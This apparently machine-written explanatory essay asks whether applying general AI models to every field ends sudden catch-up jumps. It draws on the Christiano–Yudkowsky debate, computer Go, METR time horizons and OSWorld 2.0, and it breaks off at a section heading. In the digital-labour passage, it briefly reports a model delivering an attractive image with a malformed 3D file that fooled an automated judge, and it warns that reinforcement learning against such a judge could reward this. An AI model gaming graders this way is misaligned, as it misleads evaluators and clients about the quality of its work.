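# Whether applying general AI models to every field ends sudden catch-up gains

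## Catch-up jumps and the claim that they will run out

A catch-up jump is a sudden gain in a lagging field of artificial intelligence (AI) when general methods, computing power or effort that already exist elsewhere reach that field. The usual example is the board game Go. For decades a few people wrote Go programs, which improved slowly. Then, between 2015 and 2017, the AI laboratory DeepMind took computer Go from strong amateur play to a level that no human player can match. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued that this was possible because so few people had worked seriously on Go before. Under this neglect explanation, jumps happen mainly in AI fields that had previously received little effort.

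Since then, a few large general models have spread across most of the fields where people use AI. The same model can write software, translate, prove theorems and answer medical questions. The exhaustion claim is that if jumps come from neglect, and general models leave no field neglected, then catch-up jumps should run out, and any later jump would have to come from a new general method. This goes further than Christiano did when he explained the jumps in conversations in 2021, and some steps in the argument are much weaker than others.

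### The systems and two yardsticks

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A language model's first and broadest training run consists mostly of predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. The model learns something about every field that has left a written trace, whether or not its developers care about that field. By contrast, a Go program from 2012 could play Go because someone had built it for that purpose.

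Post-training covers all the training after that first run. Developers show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Somebody has to collect the tasks and build the checkers, so a field can be well represented in the broad data and still get no post-training of its own.

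A harness is the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. On its own, the model only produces text, but a harness lets it run a program, read the error message and try again. A better harness can therefore raise a model's score without changing the model.

Two measures track the frontier, the best performance of any existing AI system. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model one score that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. A statistical fit estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from the known results, which puts models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. A leap in a single field hardly moves the index, because that field supplies only a few of the benchmarks, but a method that improved many fields at once ought to show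 up clearly.

The evaluation organisation METR developed the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR measures how long people take on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, and it will still fail at some shorter tasks.

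### Sizing a jump in years

"Sudden" needs a unit. The research group AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop, uses years of past progress. The method in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) is to take the gain since the last data point, divide it by the yearly progress before then, and subtract the years that actually went by:

jump in years = (new level − last level) ÷ past yearly progress − years elapsed

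Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. It calls a jump robust if the old trend was regular enough that the new point clearly falls outside it. Ten events in its historical collection were both large and robust.

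Measuring jumps in years of progress at the past rate is useful because it makes Elo ratings comparable with bridge spans. But the result depends heavily on how the past trend is extended. Royal Navy ship tonnage shows eleven jumps of more than ten years if the trend is extended in the usual linear or exponential way, and none if it is extended as a hyperbolic curve. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) says that choosing how to extrapolate takes judgment. It also excludes cases where a quantity goes from zero to something, because they have no past rate to compare against. This exclusion is awkward for AI, because new benchmarks often start with every system near zero.

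Some of the association between neglect and jumps comes from the way jumps are calculated. Neglected fields usually improve slowly, and the calculation divides by the past rate of progress. If the same 200-unit gain came in a field that had been moving at 20 units a year, the jump would shrink from 95 years to five. The largest measured jumps will therefore tend to be in fields that had been moving slowly, even if a given amount of new work produces the same absolute gain everywhere.

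### Computer Go, worked through

The gap between two Go players' Elo ratings gives their odds of winning, and a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. DeepMind's first AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Those versions began by studying thousands of human games, whereas AlphaGo Zero, released in 2017, started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself (DeepMind, 2017). *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that Zero beat the previously published version by 100 games to none. A blog summary with the same title (2017) lists ratings of 3,144 for the version that beat Fan Hui, 3,739 for the one that beat Lee Sedol and 5,185 for Zero.

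Christiano put a size on all this in September 2021, in an online conversation about AI forecasting between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. (Ajeya Cotra is a researcher on AI forecasting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects AI to advance in abrupt leaps where Christiano expects mostly gradual progress.) Christiano took the earlier rate of progress as about 200 Elo a year and placed the later DeepMind system about 3,200 Elo above the programs of 2012. So:

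- 3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress at the old rate
- 2012 to 2017 is 5 years
- 16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule

He then lowered this estimate to seven to nine years, because he thought that at least two of the years came from more powerful hardware during play and that ratings programs earn by playing each other tend to exaggerate differences at the top. In a later edit he gave a best guess of about ten years. He calls the system AlphaZero, which is properly the name of a DeepMind program that plays several games, but the paper he links is the AlphaGo Zero paper.

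A ten-year jump is right at AI Impacts' threshold for "moderate", so the accuracy of the inputs matters. The earlier rate of progress is uncertain. Christiano takes it from Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which predates AlphaGo and found mostly incremental, fairly smooth improvement in the areas it covered. But AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* reports a warning from a veteran Go programmer that the early ratings are poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments. If the earlier rate was 230 Elo a year, the unadjusted jump would be about nine years instead of eleven, and at 150 it would be about sixteen.

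The top of the scale is no more reliable. By the published ratings, some 2,000 of the 3,200 points lie above the AlphaGo that had already beaten a professional, so most of the jump happened in a range where strong human opponents were scarce or had run out. In an earlier session with Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky wondered whether Elo still measures the same thing as reliably far above human level, and Christiano agreed that it was extremely problematic there. The climb from the 2012 programs to that first AlphaGo was roughly 1,150 points, or nearly six years of progress in three or four years, which is a lead of two or three years.

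Yudkowsky also objected to measuring the jump in stones. In Go a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and Christiano had made his first estimate in that unit. He reckoned that progress had run at about one stone a year and that DeepMind had ended up seven to ten stones ahead of trend, with perhaps three of those due to computing power, which put it five or six years ahead. Yudkowsky asked what the history of computer chess would look like in pawn handicaps. He worried that somebody looking back can always hunt for a unit in which a surprise looks predictable, and he thought Elo was the obvious choice. He also doubted that the 2012 programs had reached the 5-dan amateur level credited to them, except perhaps under special conditions such as fast games. If they were weaker than that, the jump was larger. Christiano answered that by "stone" he only meant a fixed amount of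 Elo, about 230 points, and that the earlier Go graph dated from before AlphaGo. The second point is fair, but when he redid the calculation directly in Elo, his estimate rose from five or six years to about ten, so the suspicion that the first version understated the jump turned out to be right.

### Why Go moved so fast

Christiano told Yudkowsky and Cotra that a lot of progress at Go was possible because there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go". He thinks that, in general, things people have spent little money on are easier to improve than things they have spent a lot on. In the earlier session, he and Yudkowsky came to call this pattern "pulling an AlphaGo", which Christiano described as a large laboratory taking up a field in which a single programmer holds the record. Even then, he added, the jump amounts to a few years of progress.

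Computer Go was a neglected field before AlphaGo. A few amateurs wrote the early programs, according to the history that accompanies *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written just before the Lee Sedol match, Miles Brundage counted 15 to 20 people on DeepMind's team, more than on any earlier Go program he knew of. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing in neural networks. None of the rival programs he looked up seemed to use more than about 36 ordinary processors, and only Facebook's definitely used graphics processors, 64 of them. On one graphics processor, AlphaGo would have ranked only slightly above the best earlier programs. Brundage concluded that people were comparing two separate records, one for small teams with little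 hardware and one for a large team with an enormous amount.

One or two people built Facebook's Go program around the same broad technique, deep neural networks, and it climbed two or three amateur ranks within a few months. This is a clear example of catching up, because more than one team was applying to Go a method that had already proved itself in other fields, and even a tiny team made quick gains.

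Chess is a natural comparison because people had worked on it hard for a long time. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of more than ten years of progress in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress. That fits the neglect explanation well. But this is only one pair of games, and Christiano thought the last chess data point included only a first version of neural-network evaluation. He said he did not know what the full effect would be.

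DeepMind brought new ideas to Go as well as people and hardware, which complicates the case. AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and combined both with an existing search technique in a new way. Brundage noted that computer Go specialists had shaped that design, and that the achievement would have meant something different if DeepMind had got the same result by applying its existing Atari-playing algorithm to Go. AlphaGo Zero then stopped using human games altogether. Nobody has worked out how many of Christiano's ten years came from applying old methods to a neglected game and how many came from new methods. The distinction hardly mattered for his purposes in 2021, but it matters a lot for the exhaustion claim, because only the gains from old methods can run out in the way the claim describes.

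Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo contained very little innovation relative to earlier AI but still broke the trend in Go. One could list incremental precursors to the technology, he said, but they would not form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength. He concluded that small steps in technique can produce large steps in performance, and he expected more of them. Christiano can accept the observation but reject the conclusion, on the grounds that small steps produce large gains when nobody has yet found the easy ones, and stop doing so once many people are looking. Go cannot settle the disagreement because it was a neglected field, and both men would predict a break in trend there. A jump in a field that had already received heavy investment would be more informative. AI Impacts proposes nearly the same test. It says that a large jump in recent AI would make it expect more of them if people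 had already been working to improve the quantity that jumped, and that it has not investigated whether AlphaZero is such a case.

### From neglect to exhaustion

Laid out in steps, the exhaustion claim runs as follows.

1. Jumps in AI come mainly from neglect.
2. General models now reach every field.
3. So neglect is ending, and catch-up jumps will end with it.
4. So later jumps need new general methods.

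A "general method" here means a way of building or training AI that works across many fields. Examples include the transformer, which is the neural-network design behind most current language models, and reinforcement learning on a language model.

The first premise is a claim about history, so testing it means looking at particular fields, starting with Go and chess, to see how much money, computing power and skilled attention each had received before it jumped, and what changed just beforehand. A large jump in an already crowded field would count against the premise, and so would continued slow progress in a neglected field after a serious effort began.

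The second is a claim about the present, and one can check it field by field. The answer depends mostly on what "reach" means. A foundation model may be able to discuss a subject because the subject appeared in its training text, even though no developer has gathered specialist data for it, built post-training tasks or connected the model to the instruments used in the field. Christiano used "neglect" to mean a shortage of investment, and a general model can be available in a field that still gets little investment. Checking the claim therefore requires evidence on where people use these models, how well the models perform there, and which fields have data or equipment that the models cannot access.

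The third step is closest to what people have actually argued. Yudkowsky paraphrased Christiano as saying that Go-like leaps will not happen on the way to AGI because competing firms will already be spending all they can afford. Christiano accepted the substance of this and split it into two predictions, that well-funded things are harder to improve suddenly and that all the relevant technologies will be well funded. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the debate in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the idea with a company that never set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only because a chief executive overlooked something obvious for years. AI firms want useful products and will make any easy change that makes them much more useful. On this view there should be no overhangs, meaning unused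 potential that nobody has noticed yet.

Both versions are about what firms spend and what they aim for. The exhaustion claim relies instead on the spread of general models, which may not be a safe substitute for spending. Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2021, before most of that spread had happened. He noted that a technology can belong to a class that absorbs trillions of dollars and still be in an unusual part of it where hardly anyone has invested. Someone could then invest a billion dollars there before anyone had spent a hundred million. Christiano did expect the most important technology to be a central example of what was already earning money, but that is a forecast about which parts of the class will be neglected. It also leaves open how finely to divide AI into fields. The relevant evidence is sudden rises on individual benchmarks. When scores jump in a field that general models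 entered some time ago, either someone has only now targeted it with post-training or a better harness, in which case the catching up had not finished, or the models have improved in every field, including that one.

The evidence on the fourth step concerns abilities that current general methods supply poorly. The main candidates are continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without losing old skills), sample efficiency (how much a learner improves per example or trial) and carrying out long tasks without help. If every model lacks one of these abilities, no field can gain it by catching up with another, so a new method would have to provide it.

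Christiano's own views give reason to doubt that such a method would arrive as a jump. Yudkowsky suggested the analogy of an AI system that starts working only after somebody tells its builders about one missing technique. Christiano replied that this happens all the time to individual projects but hardly ever at the frontier, where people have already taken the easy gains. He thinks innovations start small and become important while an industry scales them up. Anyone who accepts his accounts of Go and of innovation should therefore expect few large jumps from any source once fields are no longer neglected. The fourth step is only that later jumps would need new general methods, so those methods could arrive without producing jumps.

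It also leaves out sudden increases in spending. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research and development in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year. That jump would come from doing far more of what everybody was already doing, not from a neglected field or a new method.

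## How a field falls behind and what closes the gap

Computer Go had been short of people, hardware and ideas. A field can fall behind because of an effort gap (too few people working on it), a compute gap (too little computing power), a data gap (too few examples or training tasks) or a method gap (the general method lacks an ability the field needs). Applying an existing general model can close the first three, but a method gap stays open until someone invents a way to provide the missing ability.

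### Four gaps

Machine translation in 2021 may have had an effort gap. In a conversation with Christiano that November, Yudkowsky imagined that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide were working on translation, most of them applying existing techniques to one more language or making a small change to beat the record by 1.2% and get a publication. He thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, understood text well enough that its knowledge ought to support really good translation, if someone could work out how to use it. Christiano found it quite plausible that ten competent people could significantly outperform Google Translate.

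Christiano also described the boring way to do it. Train a big language model, give it extra practice at reading one language and writing another, add matched pairs of sentences, and finish with a smaller set of high-quality examples. Every step in that recipe already existed. A general model makes an effort gap cheap to close because other people have already done most of the work for other reasons. (Neither man had studied the translation business, and Christiano said he did not know its economics, so the head counts are only guesses.)

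People also have to aim their effort at the right thing. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes Christiano's explanation of why humans pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees in a short time by evolutionary standards. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes might have made them much better at both. He thinks evolution gradually improves the traits it selects for but can change other traits extremely fast, and that human technology can also change extremely fast in features nobody is trying to improve. A busy field can therefore still have an effort gap in an ability that nobody there is measuring.

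A compute gap closes when somebody pays for more compute. In the November conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano roughly estimates that doubling the hardware is worth about one year of software progress. At that rate, a field whose programs run on 1/64 of the hardware used elsewhere is six years behind for that reason alone, since six doublings make 64. A foundation model closes much of a compute gap at once, because its developer has already paid for a training run that a small field could never have afforded.

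Data gaps are harder to close. Either the model must carry over skills from fields where data is plentiful, or people must collect the missing examples and build the missing training tasks. In *Asterisk*'s "Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?", the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considered whether training on games, code and other simulated worlds might transfer to areas where data is hard to collect. He said he would count it as evidence against a speed limit if AI systems generalised significantly from games to more open-ended tasks, or if people could build truly convincing simulations.

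Transfer could close a data gap on the day a new model comes out, whereas collecting new data may take years because people have to run experiments or write down what experts do. With collection, the field's performance will probably climb gradually. So a general model can help close a data gap without producing the sudden leap that the exhaustion claim is about.

Yudkowsky gave an example of a method gap when he described how he imagined AGI arriving. One laboratory publishes what looks like only a 20% improvement. Another then adapts it to make "online learning by gradient descent" work in an imaginary system called Living Zero. Gradient descent is the standard way to adjust a neural network to reduce its errors, and in online learning, this adjustment continues while the system is in use. When Holden Karnofsky, who was in the discussion with Christiano and Yudkowsky, asked what it meant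 that this did not yet "work at all", Yudkowsky replied that it did not yet work well enough for Living Zero to run around accumulating knowledge.

The line between a data gap and a method gap is blurry, though. If a field has a tenth of the examples that current methods need, it could catch up by collecting more or by inventing a method that needs fewer, so the shortfall can correctly be called either kind of gap. Under the exhaustion claim, these are different kinds of progress, so some future jumps will be hard to assign to either.

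### Old gaps and new ones

A small model shows which gaps can run out. The numbers are made up for illustration. Let F be the level of the best general models and D the level of a neglected field, both measured on one scale and both starting at zero. F rises by 10 units a year and D by one. After eight years:

- F = 8 × 10 = 80
- D = 8 × 1 = 8
- gap = 80 − 8 = 72

Now somebody applies the latest general model to the field, and D goes from 8 to 80 overnight. That is 72 years of progress at the field's old rate of one unit a year, but only 7.2 years at the frontier's rate of ten.

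From then on, the field switches to the newest model every three months. The frontier moves 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 units between switches, so the later steps are about 2.5 units each. Nobody can collect the original 72 units a second time. But the frontier has not stopped, and a new gap starts to form the day after each switch:

new gap = frontier speed × delay in application

(This ignores the little that the field adds by itself.)

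A delay does not have to produce jumps. If improvements reach a field continuously but always three months late, the field stays 2.5 units behind and rises at the same 10 units a year as other fields. Jumps appear when improvements arrive in batches or when an obstacle to them is suddenly removed. Regulation could be such an obstacle. Yudkowsky's example in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* is self-driving cars, which governments can keep off the road for some time after the technology is practical. Approval would then cause a jump in the amount of AI driving on public roads, but not in test-track results.

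The table shows how big the new jumps could get if a field that has kept pace with the frontier at 10 units a year stops updating for a while, then catches up all at once. The last column compares the gain, measured from just before the update, with the old pace.

| Frontier speed during the delay | Delay | New gap | Jump at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units a year | 3 months | 2.5 units | 0.25 years |
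| 10 units a year | 2 years | 20 units | 2 years |
| 40 units a year | 3 months | 10 units | 1 year |
| 40 units a year | 2 years | 80 units | 8 years |

If the frontier keeps its old speed, the jump in years equals the delay, so such a field would have to wait ten years to produce a ten-year jump, the threshold for AI Impacts' "moderate" category. If the frontier went four times as fast, a delay of two and a half years would be enough. The bottom row also has a gap of 80 units, more than the 72 that the neglected field built up over eight years. So the exhaustion claim holds in this model only while delays stay short and the frontier does not speed up much.

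A new general method, by contrast, raises F. If it adds 30 units, every field that adopts the new model within three months gains 30 units in that time, while a field with no connection to general models falls 30 units further behind. The neglected field's 72-unit catch-up raised the average across twenty fields by 72 ÷ 20 = 3.6 units. The new method raises it by 30 units if all twenty are connected. Connecting fields to the same models therefore makes one-off jumps in single fields rarer and simultaneous jumps in many fields possible.

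The model leaves a lot out. It assumes that a field gets the full benefit of a general AI model at once, but a field with a data gap might get half of the 72 units immediately and the rest slowly as data comes in. It also assumes that steady work produces steady progress on the scale being used, but some measures don't change until the work crosses a threshold. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a summary of a later discussion between Christiano, Yudkowsky and others, gives the example of the fastest Atlantic crossing. The first aircraft that could cross non-stop was much faster than the fastest ship, so the record jumped. If aircraft had had the range earlier, when they were barely faster than ships, the record probably would not have jumped. The jump happened because aircraft didn't count towards the record until they could cross the whole ocean, so it didn't require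 a neglected field or a sudden burst of effort.

### Where a field ends

All of this assumes that one can tell where a field begins and ends. A reader commenting on the conversation between Christiano and Yudkowsky objected that the predictions of the neglect explanation depend heavily on where one draws that line. When the Wright brothers came along, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was somewhat crowded. When a startup beats a large software company, one can define the field as software, which is crowded, or as the particular problem the startup solved, which perhaps nobody else had tried.

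This makes the neglect explanation too easy to defend after a surprise. Suppose a small group invents some "Technology X" that abruptly leads to AI that transforms the world. A defender can say that the jump happened in a neglected field because Technology X wasn't crowded, even though AI was. The commenter called this "reference class tennis", an old phrase for arguments in which each side keeps picking whichever comparison suits it.

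Christiano replied by defining the field by its goal. An obviously valuable goal attracts many people, who try every approach they can see. He would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the best existing one at a task people care a lot about, even one as broad as making money. "Happens sometimes but it's a minority of progress," he wrote. Another commenter added that one has to count the many startups that fail before concluding anything from the few that succeed.

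That answers the complaint about moving the boundary, at least for the future, since people can name a task and a way of measuring it before anything happens. It is less reassuring about methods, because Christiano's crowd tries the approaches it can see, and very few people may be working on an approach that hardly anybody has noticed, however valuable the goal.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had already run into the boundary problem with EfficientZero, a system published in 2021. It learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play, and scored 2.7 to 2.8 times as well as the previous best on that test. Yudkowsky's first reaction was that this result, if true, flatly falsified Christiano's view, because it was a leap in the most AGI-like part of AI, in a project where DeepMind had made a substantial effort. Christiano considered the field to be much narrower, covering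 only the task of learning Atari from very few frames. People had been studying that benchmark for only about two years, and MuZero, the DeepMind system that EfficientZero built on, had not set the record on it.

Richard Ngo, another participant, anticipated the objection that DeepMind might not have worked on learning from less data. DeepMind believes this problem matters for AGI, so neglecting it would count against the idea that people working towards AGI will produce smooth progress. Beth Barnes, who also took part, was puzzled too. EfficientZero learned to predict the next state of the game in detail, which gave it far more to learn from than the score alone. She thought this was a very obvious thing to try, and people had been talking about it since around 2018.

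Christiano and Yudkowsky would have had to settle which field the gain belonged to if it had been fortyfold, but the estimate was about fourfold. The writer Gwern extended a line on a graph to estimate that a data-efficient version of MuZero would have needed about four times as many frames to do as well, though Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that the true gain was uncertain. Christiano guessed that the two previous yearly steps had been about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold step was not extraordinary. Yudkowsky accepted that a fourfold gain over two years is normal for software, and he conceded the point after DeepMind published fairly similar results.

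Christiano put it more carefully during that argument, treating neglect as a matter of degree. He said a big jump becomes less likely as earlier progress gets slower and as more people try directly to improve the measure in question, with the probability falling continuously but never reaching zero. "Exhausted" is therefore too strong a word. Whether neglect seems exhausted also depends on how finely one divides a field into tasks. If a field consists of a hundred equally important tasks and one of them jumps by 72 units, the field's average rises by only 0.72. There will nearly always be some small task that nobody has tried to improve, so the exhaustion claim is only plausible for tasks that many people care about.

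Even if every field is crowded, a promising method may be neglected. Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, sets out Daron Acemoglu's economic argument for expecting this, using the example of electric cars before they had a mass market. Improving them would have paid little at first, because few people were buying them, and little later, because someone else's better invention would probably have replaced the improvement by the time the market grew. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* connects the same worry with what the investor Peter Thiel calls secrets, important things that one could find out but that few people know. Yudkowsky thinks it much more likely than Christiano does that such secrets lie on the way to AGI.

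Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view requires the research that leads to AGI to be mainstream, and Christiano agreed that his view depended on "something like that". He expected far more people to work on that research than worked on language models in 2021. The spread of general models could weaken this assumption, because when every field adopts the same few models, more people work on applying and improving them, and fewer may be left to try anything else.

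## How far general models have reached

A new foundation model is available to almost every field on the day its developer releases it, but availability alone doesn't end a field's neglect.

### From the model to the field

Applying a general model to a field takes roughly four steps. The training data has to include examples from the field. Developers have to build post-training tasks for it, preferably with answers that a program can check. Somebody has to write a harness that connects the model to the field's software or instruments. Finally, people in the field have to use the result. Missing examples or tasks are a data gap, while a missing harness is usually an effort gap, because the techniques for building one already exist.

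In jewellery design, general models have passed the first step but are struggling with the next two. In one project from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test of AI systems on real freelance work, the client wants a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one, delivered as a 3D model and photorealistic pictures in two colours of gold. Language models can explain what a marquise cut is, because jewellers have written about it, but producing the 3D model and pictures is much harder for them. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the version by Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is far better than earlier AI attempts but still looks unprofessional up close.

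It is also hard to check. A program can test a piece of software in seconds, but somebody has to open the ring's file in a 3D application and look at it as the client would. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to do this and tuned it to match the human graders' overall acceptance rate on earlier models. It then accepted 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whereas the human graders accepted 6.25%. So at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted were not good enough. In one case, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was malformed. Using such a judge to score attempts during reinforcement learning would risk training the model to produce more pictures like that.

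### Scores that rise together

If the same general models have reached most fields, a model that is better than its rivals in one field should usually be better in others too. Epoch AI measured the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks, using the models tested on both. A correlation of 1 means that the two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for pairs in different categories.

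Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captures about half of the variation, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compares this pattern with the old finding in psychology that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In data on 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, all 28 pairs among eight benchmarks were positively correlated.

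But some of this agreement comes from the passage of time. Epoch AI points out that models released far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, and some of its benchmarks cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. The same pattern would appear whether a developer improved one general ability or hired a separate team for each field and released their work together.

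Correlation also doesn't measure how high the scores are. If five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% in one field and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5% in another, the correlation is perfect, but a large catch-up gain could still occur in the second field. The comparison also omits any field that nobody tests.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT, 2026) examines whether AI improves in abrupt jumps across narrow groups of tasks (crashing waves) or steadily across the board (a rising tide). The researchers collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They found little evidence of abrupt jumps, as one would expect if general models had already reached these tasks and were improving in all of them at once. However, the study includes only text-based tasks that a language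 model could address, so it leaves out the fields most likely to be lagging.

### Time horizons outside software

METR's main time-horizon series covers mostly software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the same idea to nine existing benchmarks to see whether progress in other fields was keeping up, using published scores and estimates of how long the tasks take people.

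The method assumes that success falls along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as tasks get longer. A number called β sets how steeply it falls, so that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. Where a benchmark publishes only an overall score, METR borrows the value from its software tasks, about 0.6, which makes the factor about 1.82. Take a model with a horizon of one hour, which has even odds on a one-hour task. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so:

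- odds of failure = 1.82 × 1.82 ≈ 3.3 to 1
- chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 3.3) ≈ 23%

METR infers a model's time horizon from its published benchmark score. The estimate becomes unreliable when the horizon is much shorter or longer than the benchmark's typical task.

Science questions, contest mathematics and programming all had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use, in which the AI operates a desktop or a website as a person would, were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. METR measured Tesla's driving software by how far the car goes before the driver has to take over. It was improving much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any of these fields.

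A fiftyfold difference means computer use is only a little under two years behind, because 50 is between five and six doublings and each takes four months. METR also puts the lag at about two years. If both fields keep doubling every four months, computer use will stay two years behind, and a constant delay doesn't cause a jump.

Driving is falling further behind. In 20 months, a horizon that doubles every four months becomes 32 times longer, while the driving horizon only doubles, so the ratio between them grows sixteenfold. The potential gain from a sudden catch-up therefore keeps growing, if general models can help with driving at all. Tesla may not represent the field, though. METR thinks the robotaxi company Waymo is probably far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data.

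Time horizons aren't a useful measure in every field. In video understanding, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The drop is so small that extrapolating to 50% accuracy would give an absurdly long horizon. Video length is a poor guide to how hard a question is, because the answer may depend on only a few moments.

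METR's choice of fields also limits what its comparison can show about neglect. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to improve models on them with reinforcement learning, and people may tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are barely represented. Because the data include so few short-horizon fields, METR says it doesn't know whether such fields will catch up or stagnate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably span several orders of magnitude. If so, some fields are much further behind than computer use was.

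### Long jobs on a computer

Computer use shows most clearly what happened next. The original OSWorld benchmark, which METR used, has tasks that take people about two minutes each. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was scoring 83.5% on a verified version. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) therefore introduced 108 new jobs with a median length of 1.6 hours. In one, the AI system has to file an expense claim by reading the policy, finding the right amounts among messy receipts, checking them against a bank account, dealing with a new email that arrives halfway through, and asking the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

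In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score for full completion, at 20.6%. Its average partial score was higher, at 54.8%, because most attempts passed some of each job's roughly 27 checkpoints and missed others.

METR's formula suggests that length could explain most of the fall from 83.5% to 20.6%. If every task had its benchmark's median length and β were 0.6, then:

- 83.5% on two-minute tasks would mean a horizon of about 13 minutes
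- 20.6% on 96-minute tasks would mean a horizon of about 20 minutes

The two estimates are close, considering that one set of tasks is 48 times as long as the other. They also fit the earlier trend. Dividing 50 to 200 minutes by 50 gives a horizon of one to four minutes, roughly where computer use stood in March 2025. Doubling every four months for fifteen months would multiply that by about 13, giving 13 to 52 minutes. So computer use seems to have kept growing at about its old pace, without closing its two-year gap. The numbers are much too rough to rule out a modest jump.

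A job's length only partly explains how hard it is for AI systems. XLANG Lab found that AI systems often struggle with jobs people find easy. On jobs longer than 163 minutes, full completion fell to zero for every model it plotted, whereas the formula would predict about a 14% chance for a model with a 20-minute horizon.

The reasons for failure have changed too. METR had suggested poor tools as one explanation for the short horizons, since the original *OSWorld* found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures it examined. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the models handle the screen well enough, but they forget constraints, miss information that arrives during the job, guess when they should ask, and don't check their work. Those weaknesses would hurt a model in any long job, so better knowledge of desktop software probably wouldn't fix them.

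Scores have risen since June, but the best models still fail to finish most of the jobs. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists full completion rates of 31.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Snorkel AI, which co-authored the benchmark, ran the first test, and Meta ran the second. Anthropic reports 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but on modified tasks with modified grading. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but this is a partial score and isn't comparable with the others. An August release of the benchmark also changed some tasks and grading, so the exact gain since June is uncertain.

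A better harness has already closed part of the gap. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between three copies of the same model. A manager keeps a record of the job and hands out one piece at a time. An executor does that piece without seeing the history of the earlier ones, and an auditor checks what was done but can't change anything. With this harness, the score of Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus on OSWorld 2.0 rose from 2.8% to 8.3%.

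That comparison overstates the harness's benefit, because the executor could use a command line as well as the screen, while the 2.8% came from a run with one action at a time. WeaveBench, a benchmark of jobs that mix the two kinds of interface, allows a fairer test. Ma and colleagues kept the model, underlying tools and permissions the same, and the harness raised the pass rate from 51.8% to 80.7%. So the model could already do many of those jobs, and a few people with a good idea about organising the work were enough to bring that ability out. There was still an effort gap in a field that general models had supposedly reached.

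### Freelance projects

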